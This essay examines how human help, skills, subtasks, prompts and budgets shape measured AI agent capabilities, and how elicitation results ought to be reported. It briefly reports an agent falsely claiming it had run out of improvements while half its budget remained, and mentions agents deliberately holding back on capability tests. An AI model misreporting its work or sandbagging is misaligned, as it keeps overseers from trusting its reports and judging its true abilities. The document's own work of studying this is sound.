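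This is a clear improvement, although the estimates were still too low on eight of the ten tasks. For the freon task, the estimate was 24% and the true rate was 91%. The method assumes that an agent can never recover from an action the expert rejects, which lowers the estimate. It also assumes that the later turns would have gone equally well after any of the accepted actions. Since the agent always continues from the best one, this may raise the estimate. The expert has to judge every sampled action, so the method takes even more human work than the original.

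Højmark and colleagues recommend looking to the methods that physicists and engineers use for rare events. One of these, weighted ensemble sampling, runs many copies of a process, duplicates the promising ones and adjusts their weights so that the total probability stays correct. They don't test it on agents.

### What the bits still measure

The UK AI Security Institute gives the bits a more modest purpose, which is to distinguish agents that are close to having a capability from those that are far away. The bits can support that comparison if the task, the expert and the number of sampled actions are the same and the agents take about the same number of steps. A lower total then means that the expert did not have to look as far down the agent's list of actions.

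The individual choices are more informative than their total in bits. If an expert accepts the agent's most probable action eight times, the total is 8 bits, though the expert may have contributed nothing. A single choice of the sixteenth most probable action counts as 8.09 bits, and in that case the agent would probably not have found the right action without help. So testers should publish the full list of choices, along with the number of trivial steps.

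People can also steer an agent without meaning to. By default, the UK AI Security Institute's version requires a person to approve every action, even in end-to-end runs, because an agent with internet access might send spam or delete files. Rejecting an action effectively corrects the agent, because it learns to try something else. The log should record each rejection and the reason for it, since an agent that had several actions rejected during a run had some help.

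### Subtasks as guidance

A list of subtasks can help an agent even if nobody intervenes during the run. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, divided 40 hacking challenges into sequences of questions, each ending with the original goal of finding a secret text called a flag. They could therefore compare how often an agent found the flag with and without the earlier questions. The results for one attempt per challenge were:

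| Model | Without subtasks | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% |

One challenge is worth 2.5 points, so most of these differences amount to one or two challenges and could be luck. Together, the eight models solved 31 challenges without subtasks and 35 with them. In a further experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had three attempts at each challenge in four harnesses. Subtasks never lowered the score in that experiment, and the largest gain was from 10% to 20%.

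The guided agents also had more steps. They could take five per subtask, while the unguided agents had 15 for the whole challenge. With five subtasks, that makes 25 steps against 15, so some of the gain may come from the extra steps.

The questions themselves can reveal answers. In one challenge, the agent has to bypass a one-time password. The second question asks which file contains the weakness, and the third names that file when it asks about the faulty operator. In the example that Zhang and colleagues print, GPT-4o got the second question wrong, read the file's name in the third and then found the flag. This shows that GPT-4o could exploit the weakness once it knew where to look, but not that it could have found the file by itself.

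### Help written into the harness

A prompt that describes how to do the work is harder to recognize as help than expert choices or subtasks, because it may look like part of the harness. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, studied this kind of help by varying the instructions while keeping the task the same. The agent, Claude Code, had to choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 for a model that answers questions about images. In each of ten rounds, it could choose examples, train the model and see the model's scores on eight benchmarks.

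The researchers tested five levels of support:

- With the open prompt, the agent received only the goal, the rules and the necessary commands.
- A list of strategies added suggestions such as balancing the sources or removing duplicates.
- Optional papers gave the agent summaries of published methods to consult if it wished.
- Required evidence made it write down an observation from its data or earlier results and a hypothesis before every change.
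- Required methods made it adapt a published method in every round and rotate among different categories of method.

The scores below come from the best round of each session. For comparison, training on 10,000 randomly chosen examples gave an average score of 31.9, and training on all 665,000 gave 37.1. The last column shows how often the agent switched to a new kind of strategy.

| Support | Average score | Best session | Rounds with a new kind of strategy |
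|---|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% |
| List of strategies | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% |
| Optional papers | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% |
| Required evidence | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% |
| Required methods | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% |

The optional support hardly affected the scores. The agent mentioned more ideas in its plans but mostly kept adjusting how many examples to take from each source. Requiring evidence made its reasoning look much better, and the share of shallow changes fell from 47% to 9%. However, its average score also fell.

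Kang and colleagues emphasise the best session with required methods, which scored 34.9. The average with required methods was only 0.3 points higher than with the open prompt, and the sessions ranged from 32.6 to 34.9. In one of the agent's own checks, changing the random seed but not the selection rule moved the score by 0.8 points. The experiment is good evidence that the instructions changed what the agent tried, but weak evidence that they improved its typical result.

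The best session shows how a rule can make an agent persist. The agent's first five attempts to adapt a published method all scored below that session's random baseline. An agent free to choose might well have gone back to adjusting the sources. In the sixth round, it selected the examples that the untrained model predicted worst, which raised the score to 33.7. In the ninth, it also removed the most extreme of these as probable noise and reached 34.9.

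Kang and colleagues say the agent composed this strategy without human design input, which is true in that no one had specified this particular combination of methods. But the researchers had prepared the summaries of methods, required the agent to use them and banned a list of easy strategies. The agent deserves credit for choosing, adapting and combining the methods, but the summaries and rules count as help from the researchers.

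They acknowledge the general problem, noting that heavier support can raise performance while reducing autonomy. They propose reporting results on a ladder of support: an open instruction, a broad prompt, a list of skills, skills that the agent can execute, and a scripted pipeline. For the search-page bug, these steps might look like this:

| Level of support | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
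| Open instruction | The user's complaint |
| Broad prompt | Advice to consider several possible causes |
| List of skills | The names of debugging methods, including a check for rounding errors |
| Executable skill | A procedure for tracing how the code rounds numbers |
| Scripted pipeline | A program that runs the trace, opens the faulty file and asks the model for one corrected line |

The agent could produce the same patch at every level of help. With the open instruction, it has to find the method, find the fault and write the repair, while in the pipeline it only has to write the repair.

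## What an agent can obtain without help

Two people can get very different results from the same agent, and both results can differ from what the agent would achieve alone. An experienced engineer may improve on the agent's unaided performance by supplying a debugging method that it would never have found. A beginner may stop a run too early or send the agent to the wrong file, and end up with less than if they had let it work alone. People often don't step back in such cases because they don't know their help is doing harm.

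### The cost of finding

Much human help consists of pointing the agent to something that already exists. Codex, Claude Code and other harnesses now support skills, which are files of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent can load when a task calls for them. Suppose an agent picks the right skill from its library 40% of the time. It succeeds on 80% of tasks with that skill and on 30% without it. Left alone, it succeeds on

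0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50

or 50% of tasks. If a person hands it the right skill every time, it succeeds on 80%. The 30-point gap is the cost of finding. If *p* is the chance of picking the right skill, *s* the success rate with it and *w* the success rate without it, then

cost of finding = (1 − *p*)(*s* − *w*)

A tester who always hands over the right skill measures *s*, which says nothing about *p*.

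Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, measured this cost on 84 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that includes hand-written skills for each task. In the most generous condition, the agent had the right skills and an instruction to load all of them. In a harder condition, it had to search for them among about 34,000 skills from public repositories. Each model ran three times per task, in its own harness:

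| Model | No skills | Agent searches | Agent told to load the right skills | Share of the gain obtained by searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4% | 40.1% | 55.4% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20.5% | 26.7% | 41.2% | 30% |

The right skills raised Claude's score by 20 points, but it gained fewer than 5 points when it searched for skills itself. These figures are rough, since a few points on 84 tasks could be luck. They also don't show that Kimi is the best model at finding skills, because its better result may be due to its harness.

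Most of the drop in Claude's score occurred before it had to search for skills. When the right skills were available but Claude could choose whether to load them, its score fell from 55.4% to 51.2%. It fell to 43.5% when unsuitable skills were mixed in, and searching the whole collection lowered it by only another 3 points. Even when only the right skills were available, Claude loaded all of them in just 49% of runs. Recognising a useful skill from its name and description was therefore a larger problem than searching for one.

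The formula assumes that a wrong choice does no harm. When Liu and colleagues removed the right skills from the collection, Kimi and Qwen scored slightly lower than with no skills at all. If wrong skills cut the success rate in the invented example from 30% to 20%, the unaided agent would succeed on 44% of tasks instead of 50%. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) reports, however, that a related skill can help even if it isn't the designated right one. Even the right skill doesn't help an agent that runs out of time or lacks a necessary program.

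How much an agent loses by having to find skills itself also depends on its search tool. Claude's top three results contained 24% of the right skills on average with keyword search, and 57% with search by meaning. In *Graph-of-Skills* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 25.0% on SkillsBench with an ordinary skill library, 19.3% with search by meaning, and 31.0% with a search that also considers which skills depend on others. A figure for what an agent can find by itself therefore measures the model and its search tool together.

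Some skills contain much of the answer. One SkillsBench task asks for the days on which monitoring stations recorded flooding. Its skills specify which service to query, give the web address of the flood thresholds and include code for counting the days. Whoever supplies these skills has done part of the task as well as finding the skills for the agent, so part of Claude's 20 points comes from help with the task itself.

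To estimate *s* and *w*, testers need to run the same tasks with the skills available and with the skills removed. Zhang (2026) explains in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* why they can't use a log to compare runs in which the agent loaded a skill with runs in which it didn't. The agent chose when to load a skill, and if it did so mainly on hard tasks, the runs with skills may have a lower success rate even though the skills helped.

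### Lessons from earlier tasks

Skills can also come from an agent's past work. In *EconSkills*, Quan and Liu (2026) ran a test similar to the comparison of raw and distilled memory proposed earlier. Their agent, built on GPT-5 mini, had to find economic figures on official websites. For each of 100 tasks, they had the record of a solved task that used the same website but differed in a detail such as the date or data series.

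The agent solved 41.0% of the tasks without help and 49.3% with a skill distilled from the matching record. With the raw record in its prompt, it solved 7.0%, and its runs ended after 8 steps on average instead of 20. An agent that could search the record instead of receiving all of it might have done better.

Both conditions gave the agent the right record or skill. Across all 360 tasks in the benchmark, the agent did about as well with five skills retrieved from the full library of 50 as it did with none. The retrieved skills worked best when the library contained a direct match, but approximate matches on the other tasks cancelled out the benefit.

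GPT-5, a larger model than the agent's, wrote the distilled skills, using only runs that had passed the benchmark's automatic check. The 8-point gain therefore includes lessons from a stronger model and information from the scorer.

### SkillBuffBench

*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to separate the value of a skill's content from the difficulty of finding it. An agent attempts each task without skills, with skills that a person has selected, and with a library it has to choose from, using the same tools and budget each time. The improvement in performance from no skills to selected skills measures the value of the content, and the drop from selected skills to the library measures the difficulty of finding the right ones. Skills are not allowed to contain the answer to a particular task. The log records which skills the agent was offered, loaded and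 used, so a tester can tell whether a failing agent never found the skill or found it and failed anyway.

The design repeats all three conditions with memory off and on. With memory off, every run starts in a new workspace without any history. With it on, the agent can use what it kept from earlier successful runs, so an agent with a good memory may have to find a skill only once. Suppose the same skill suits every task in the invented example, and the agent recognises its value after one use and makes a note of it. The chance that it has the right skill by the fourth task is then 87% (1 − 0.6⁴), and its success rate on that task is about 74%, compared with 50% on the first. A test that erases the agent's memory after every task would not measure this improvement.

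The full experiment consists of 3,168 runs. It covers four harnesses, 11 models and four research tasks, with three repeats of each combination. In one task the agent measures how oxygen moves through a solid, and in another it identifies a crystal from a diffraction pattern. The November 2026 version contains no results because the runs were still in progress.

Four tasks are very few for the planned analysis. Dong and colleagues will estimate uncertainty by drawing tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the average gain each time. If all four tasks show a gain, every draw will too, so the interval can't include zero. But even if skills made no difference, all four tasks would show a gain by chance about one time in 16. The memory condition also seems to let an agent consult its earlier success on the same task, in which case the memory would partly supply the answer.

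### Budgets that agents leave unspent

An agent can also fail to use resources it already has. In experiments from June 2026, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote instructions for a second model that composed poems. A hidden judge, also a model, scored the poems by preferences that the agent had to work out. The agent could request a fixed maximum number of scores, and the limits tested included 100, 1,000 and 10,000. As the limit rose, the agent requested more scores but a smaller share of the number allowed.

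The experimenters tried several changes to the prompt and harness. In one, they told the agent in the prompt that near-perfect results, around 9 on the judge's scale, were possible and that a score of 4 was far from the best. With a budget of 1,000 scores, this addition alone raised GPT-5.5's final result from 0.133 to 0.412 on a normalised scale. In another change, called handoff, they replaced the agent with a fresh copy whenever it submitted, and gave the copy a summary and all the files. Handoff combined with a fuller prompt that also gave general advice on searching roughly doubled performance at every budget.

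Forcing the agent to continue worked badly. When the harness kept the agent running until it had used 95% of the budget, the agent used the remainder to re-score instructions it had already tested, in large batches. When the harness answered every submission with a request to work harder, the agent claimed in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of improvements. On average, those runs had more than half of their budget left.

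Only part of the doubling counts as unaided performance. The sentence telling the agent that a near-perfect solution existed is task-specific help, because the agent had no other way of knowing this, and it was apparently very valuable for its length. Handoff would work the same way on any task, so it belongs in the description of the harness. With 1,000 scores, handoff and frequent compaction used about 2.4 times as many tokens as the same prompt without them. The experiments cover only one kind of task, but they show that an agent's default behaviour can be a poor guide to what it could do with the same budget.

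### Agents that write their own tools

Agents might need much less human help if they could write their own skills and improve their own harnesses, but the results so far are mixed. According to Dong and colleagues, SkillsBench found that hand-written skills raised scores by 16.6 points on average, but skills the models wrote for themselves were no substitute.

Systems that do better usually receive more help from their developers than the word "self-evolving" suggests. *SKILLFOUNDRY* (2026) describes a system that extracts skills from scientific resources, tests each one, and repairs and retests those that fail until they pass or are dropped. The system writes the skills, but its developers decided what a skill has to pass. *SkillOS* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to manage a collection of skills. In one household task, an agent without memory searched irrelevant containers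 for a CD until it ran out of steps. With *SkillOS*, it retrieved a skill that advised looking around light sources, which was the advice it needed because the CD was under a desk lamp. This kind of training needs a reward, which counts as supplied help, although after training the ability to manage skills counts as built in.

Liu and colleagues came closer to testing unaided improvement. Their agent searched a collection for skills, attempted the task, judged its own attempt without access to the official checker, and rewrote the skills before trying again. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Claude scored 57.7% without skills, 61.4% with the skills it found and 65.5% after rewriting them. On SkillsBench, rewriting raised Claude's score from 40.1% to 48.2% but lowered Kimi's from 33.5% to 26.7%. When the collection lacked the hand-written skills, rewriting didn't help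 Claude.

In this experiment the agent scored its own work. People still supplied the goal, the instruction to rewrite the skills, a guide to writing good ones and the budget for an extra attempt. Some of the gain may come from that budget. Zhang cites work by Hajimiri and colleagues in which the benefit of such additions could disappear once a plain web agent had 15 steps instead of 10 and a shortened view of each page. A fair test of the rewritten skills would give the plain agent the same amount of computation for a first attempt.

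The scorer is the most important of these contributions, because the agent uses it to decide which changes to keep. On a new project, an agent can run the project's own tests but won't have hidden tests like a benchmark's, and the same limit applies when it chooses among 32 patches.

### How often people step in

There is little public evidence on how much help agents receive in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that, over the previous six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's researchers set the tasks, and an automated classifier judged whether the agents had completed them.

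The agents might have succeeded without help on some of the tasks where they received it. Suppose agents succeed on 50 tasks out of 100, 28 of them after an intervention and 22 without one. If interventions never cause a failure, the agents' unaided success rate is somewhere between 22% and 50%. OpenAI could narrow this range by withholding help on a random sample of tasks.

OpenAI published newer estimates on 18 November. In October, agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without intervention, up from 13% in March, and 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23% (TechRadar, *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*). OpenAI warned that part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026).

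That warning matters because success varied widely between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing software for inference, the running of trained models. A researcher who learns to delegate the monitoring and do the programming themselves will see a higher success rate from the same agent. The researcher is helping the agent by choosing suitable tasks, but the log of a run doesn't record that help.

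### Novices in a laboratory

Users can also get less from a model than it can provide. In a trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory work. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

If the two groups were about the same size, these percentages mean that four people succeeded in one and five in the other. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. With so few successes and a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way, the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. The models dated from mid-2025, so newer ones might help more.

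The trial is good evidence that giving novices a chatbot did not greatly improve their results, but it doesn't show why. The models may have lacked practical knowledge, or the novices may have asked the wrong questions, misjudged the answers or struggled with the manual laboratory work. A third group of novices could help separate these explanations. An experienced biologist would question the same models and pass the answers on to this group unedited. If this group did much better, the models had useful knowledge that the other novices failed to draw out. If it did no better, the limit was more likely the models' knowledge or the novices' laboratory technique.

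### Which quantity answers which question

The right test therefore depends on who will be using the agent, or whether anyone will:

| Question | What to measure | Help to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Could a skilled group misuse the model? | Practical resource of that group | Any skills, training and checking its experts could supply |
| Could a novice misuse it? | Practical resource of a novice | What novices can think of or download |
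| What could an agent do if it acted alone? | Unaided performance | No task-specific help, but every tool within its reach |
| Should a company buy it? | Practical resource and its cost | What the company's staff would supply |

In the invented example, the relevant figure for a skilled group is 80%, because its experts know which skill to use. Testing with experts would overstate what a novice could do today. But that gap can shrink quickly if somebody publishes the right skill with a clear description, since the novice then only has to recognise it.

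To measure what an agent can do alone, testers should remove the hints and rescues but keep general improvements such as handoff. Without those improvements, they may mistake an early stop for a lack of ability. They should also let the agent work for a long time and keep its notes, since an agent that finds a skill once can use it again. Clymer's distinction between bounding a human adversary and bounding the model's own behaviour also applies here, because a low score would not be reassuring if the agent had deliberately held back.

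A company has to decide whether help is worth paying for. Suppose the agent in the example costs $4 a task, and paying an employee to choose the right skill adds $6. With help, the company pays $10 a task and has to repair 20% of the results. Without help, it pays $4 and has to repair 50%. If each repair costs *F*, the two options cost the same when

4 + 0.5*F* = 10 + 0.2*F*

which gives *F* = $20. If repairs cost less than that, the company should let the agent choose its own skills, even though it will fail more often.

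## How to report an elicited result

Unless the tester reports what help an agent had, a reader can't tell whether it earned its score alone or with an expert's help. Published studies often leave out much more basic facts. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Among the papers audited in full text that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% stated whether the mode was on. Only 18.4% of all papers audited in full text gave the date of the test. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested.

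### How far behind the tested models were

The audit's best-known figure is a gap measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150:

gap = index of the best model available on the test date − index of the best model the paper tested

A study that tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142) when GPT-5 was the strongest available model would have a gap of 8 points.

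The abstract gives a median gap of 10.85 points, and the latest results give 10.45. Starace cites the gap as a finding about 4,766 papers, but the median comes from a larger set of 12,668. The smaller number counts only the papers whose full text the researchers could retrieve.

Most of these papers don't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assume the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. If the test was actually a year before publication, they are comparing the model with rivals that may not have existed yet. Among papers that give a test date, the median gap is only 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also be more careful to test recent models, so the assumed dates may not explain the whole difference. Still, 3.52 points is the safer estimate of how far behind a model was when it was tested.

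The main analysis also assumes that papers mentioning only "ChatGPT" used an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers instead chose the version by date, the median fell to 9.01.

Gringras and Salahshoor call the wider problem the "publication elicitation gap", but the index gap doesn't measure elicitation. A study would have an index gap of zero if it gave the newest model a terrible prompt, and might have a gap of 10 if it put an older model in an excellent harness. The researchers reran none of the studies, so the index gap also doesn't show that a newer model would have reversed any result. They say plainly that a large gap doesn't make a result wrong.

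### What the reporting schemes cover

The AI Security Institute wrote its elicitation checklist for its own researchers. They have to set a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They also report which methods worked and which failed, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. Sharing failures inside the Institute doesn't help an outside reader who wants to know how many prompts the researchers tried before the published one.

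Two official documents are meant for wider use. NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026. It sets out voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft and comes from NAAIMES, a network of ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU, that works on methods for testing AI. Under its guidance, evaluators should record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final one.

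NAAIMES also sensibly says that evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but may use different prompts for different models if they want to know what each can do at its best. The guidance is limited mainly by its scope, since it excludes tests of agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them, and doesn't cover how to interpret results.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed standard for developers' reports on chemical and biological risks. It has 28 criteria, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. For full credit on elicitation, a report must describe the prompts and how the testers designed them, the tools, the harness, any fine-tuning data, the limits on time or tokens, and settings such as temperature. Another criterion covers results under alternative conditions, such as different tools or safeguards. If the testers ran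 no such comparisons, the report must explain why.

The standard covers only the reporting, so a badly designed test can still get full marks if the report describes it well. It also treats the choice among several answers as a sampling detail. In one of its example passages, the testers generate five answers to each question and keep the highest-scoring one. That requires somebody who can score the answers, and the passage doesn't cover whether an attacker would have such a person. It does include the labour involved, such as six researchers over eight weeks, although the criterion doesn't strictly require this.

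*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, divides an agent system into model, scaffold and world. The world includes the workspace and the knowledge the agent can reach, which many reports confuse with the harness. The paper's reporting template describes the system from four perspectives: identity, policy, budget and trace. The paper applies this template to public claims that AI systems had solved open mathematical problems, and finds that the reports lacked information needed to separate the model's contribution from the support around it.

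This is a useful way to find omissions, though even complete disclosure wouldn't settle how many points belong to the model.

### One agent, five scores

Most of this information can go in a table with one row for each addition. The table should also show who supplied the addition and whether a user will have it. Suppose testers want to know how many of 100 bugs an agent can fix. They haven't used these bugs for tuning, and expert time costs $100 an hour.

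1. With a shell and one attempt, the agent fixes 20 bugs. Each attempt costs $1.
2. The agent works through 50 separate practice bugs for $50 and, without being told to, keeps notes. With the notes it fixes 34 of the 100 bugs. Reading them raises the cost to $1.20 a bug.
3. An expert spends six hours writing five worked examples, and the score rises to 46%. Three earlier sets of examples hadn't helped. They took 12 hours of expert time and $300 of test runs, so the total cost is $600 + $1,200 + $300 = $2,100.
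4. The agent makes 16 attempts at each bug, for $24. The benchmark's hidden tests pick out a correct patch whenever there is one, and the score reaches 71%.
5. For the 29 bugs still unsolved, an expert chooses among the agent's proposed actions. Each takes an hour of the expert's time and $20 of computation, and 12 more bugs get fixed. The extra cost is 29 × $120 = $3,480, or about $35 a bug when spread over all 100.

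In the table below, the score and the cost per bug include everything added so far. The other columns describe only the new addition.

| Addition | Score | Supplied by | One-off cost | Cost per bug | Expert labour | Task information | Failed tries | Available in deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell, one attempt | 20% | Developer | None | $1 | None | None | None | Yes |
| Persistent notes | 34% | Agent | $50 | $1.20 | None | Its own earlier work | None | Yes, after some practice |
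| Five worked examples | 46% | Expert | $2,100 | $1.50 | 18 hours | Five solved bugs | Three sets | Yes, if the developer includes them |
| 16 attempts and a checker | 71% | Benchmark's authors | None | $24 | None | Up to 4 bits a bug | None | No, a new bug has no hidden tests |
| Expert choosing actions | 83% | Expert | None | $59 | 29 hours | 9 bits a bug on average | None | Only if the user has an expert |

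The failed sets of examples account for $1,500 of the $2,100. Reporting only the six successful hours would make the examples look much easier to find than they were.

The gain at each step depends on the order in which the testers added the aids. The notes appear to add 14 points and the examples 12. If the testers had added the examples first and reached 40%, the examples would have added 20 points and the notes 6. Calculating Shapley shares would require scores for other combinations, which the table lacks. The expert's 12 points are even more specific to this order, because the expert saw only bugs that remained unsolved after 16 attempts.

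The average of 9 bits also doesn't show how unevenly the expert helped. All 900 bits went to 29 bugs, an average of about 31 bits for each of those.

### What the table allows each reader to conclude

A buyer can expect the agent to fix roughly 46% of bugs, at $1.50 a bug, if the product includes the examples and the buyer's bugs resemble those in the test. That is about $3.26 per successful repair, before the cost of checking the patches. With only 100 bugs in the test, the score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The buyer shouldn't expect 71% without the hidden tests. Sixteen attempts might still help a buyer with good tests of its own, but the testers would have to repeat the sixteen-attempt run with those tests to measure the gain.

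Suppose someone is assessing misuse and the 100 tasks are computer break-ins. A skilled group could write its own examples and supply an expert, and it would have a checker too, since it could often see whether a break-in had worked. The 83% row is the relevant one for such a group, but only as a lower bound, because a determined group could use far more than the testers' 47 hours of expert labour.

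The agent acting alone scored 34%. The 20% score is too low to represent an agent acting alone because it was measured without memory, and every score from 46% up includes an expert's work. But an agent acting alone could also retry, using its own tests to choose among the results. The table has no row for this because the testers added repeated attempts only after the examples. To measure it, they would need to run one more condition, with the notes and 16 attempts but without the examples or the hidden tests. A novice attacker without the examples might also retry, and the table has no row for that either. It is therefore better to decide which claims the report should support before choosing which rows to run.

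Each score invites at least one claim that it can't support:

| Score | Unsupported claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | The agent can fix only a fifth of the bugs by itself | It had no notes and only one attempt |
| 34% | A new customer will get this result on the first day | The agent needed 50 practice bugs to build up its notes |
| 46% | The agent found the method without help | An expert demonstrated it |
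| 71% | A customer will receive correct patches for 71% of bugs | The benchmark's tests chose the patches |
| 83% | No attacker could do better | The testers tried only a few methods |

Converting the 9 bits into a 1 in 512 chance that the agent would succeed alone would also be a mistake, because Højmark and colleagues found that such estimates can be badly wrong.

### Tuning on the test tasks

All of these scores would be less trustworthy if the testers had developed the notes, examples or prompts on the same 100 bugs. Suppose they try 20 prompts on 50 bugs, and every prompt has a true success rate of 40%. If the prompts' scores vary independently, the best one will average about 53%, but the same prompt will average only 40% on new bugs. In practice, the scores tend to rise and fall together because the prompts face the same bugs, so the error is usually smaller. It still grows with the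 number of prompts, and a reader who sees only the best score can't estimate it.

NAAIMES calls tuning on the reported tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, which the testers examine by hand
- a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the tasks, for comparing prompts and settings
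- an evaluation set with the remaining 20% to 30%, which they use only for the final score

These proportions work badly for small benchmarks. If testers keep 25 of 100 bugs for the final score, a result of 46% has a margin of error of almost 20 points either way. NAAIMES treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks matters more. Agent benchmarks are often small, so testers may be better off tuning on fewer tasks, or on tasks from another source.

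The evaluation set also has to match the claim. If the practice bugs and the final bugs come from the same project, a good score shows that the notes help with new bugs in that project. To claim that the agent can handle unfamiliar projects, the testers would need to hold back whole projects for the final test.

If testers change the prompt after reading the failures on the evaluation set, that set becomes another tuning set. If they repair spurious failures during the final test, as METR's protocol allows, the report should list every repair and give the score without the repairs.

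The answers to the GAIA questions that Starace used are public, so models may have seen them in training. Starace's careful plan included a held-out test on GAIA questions whose answers are not public, but Starace didn't run it. Possible memorisation casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the differences between the three harnesses, since a memorised answer would probably help a model in all of them.

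An outside organisation can also keep the tasks secret. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST now tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that process both images and text. Secrecy makes it much harder to tune a model on the test. But a developer who never sees the failures can't tell if, say, half of them came from a badly formatted tool call. Public practice tasks in the same format would reduce that problem.

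### Cost, secrecy and misuse

Developers can object that full reporting takes too much time. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the work by asking mainly for information that a rigorous test already produces. When they wrote sample answers, a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. Recording failed prompts and expert hours also takes little time if testers do it as they go, but reconstructing them months later may be impossible.

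Extra test runs are a more serious expense, but in the invented example the first three rows cost only $100, $120 and $150 to run on the 100 bugs, while the last two cost $2,400 and $3,480. A developer who has paid for the 83% score could publish the three cheaper scores for about 6% of the total cost of running the tests. The objection is stronger for small outside evaluators, and NAAIMES describes which practices they should put first as an open question.

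A company may also have good commercial reasons to keep its prompts and harness private. It can fill in most of the table without revealing them. For example, it can report that five examples took 18 hours of expert work, including three failed sets, without printing any of them. When the details matter, McCaslin and colleagues would let the company show them to an independent party, such as a government institute, which confirms in the published report that the work was adequate. Readers have to trust that party's judgement, and other researchers still can't repeat the test, but this is much better evidence than the company's word alone.

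The objection about misuse is the hardest to answer, because a good report on eliciting a dangerous ability can also serve as instructions. The standard allows developers to black out hazardous parts of sample questions and leave out methods for defeating safeguards, provided they share these with a third party. Sometimes even the scores may reveal too much. If a table showed that five examples turned a harmless agent into a capable attacker, criminals would learn where to focus their efforts. In such a case, the developer should give the full table to a government institute and publish only the overall result, the total effort and a clear statement that it has withheld the breakdown.
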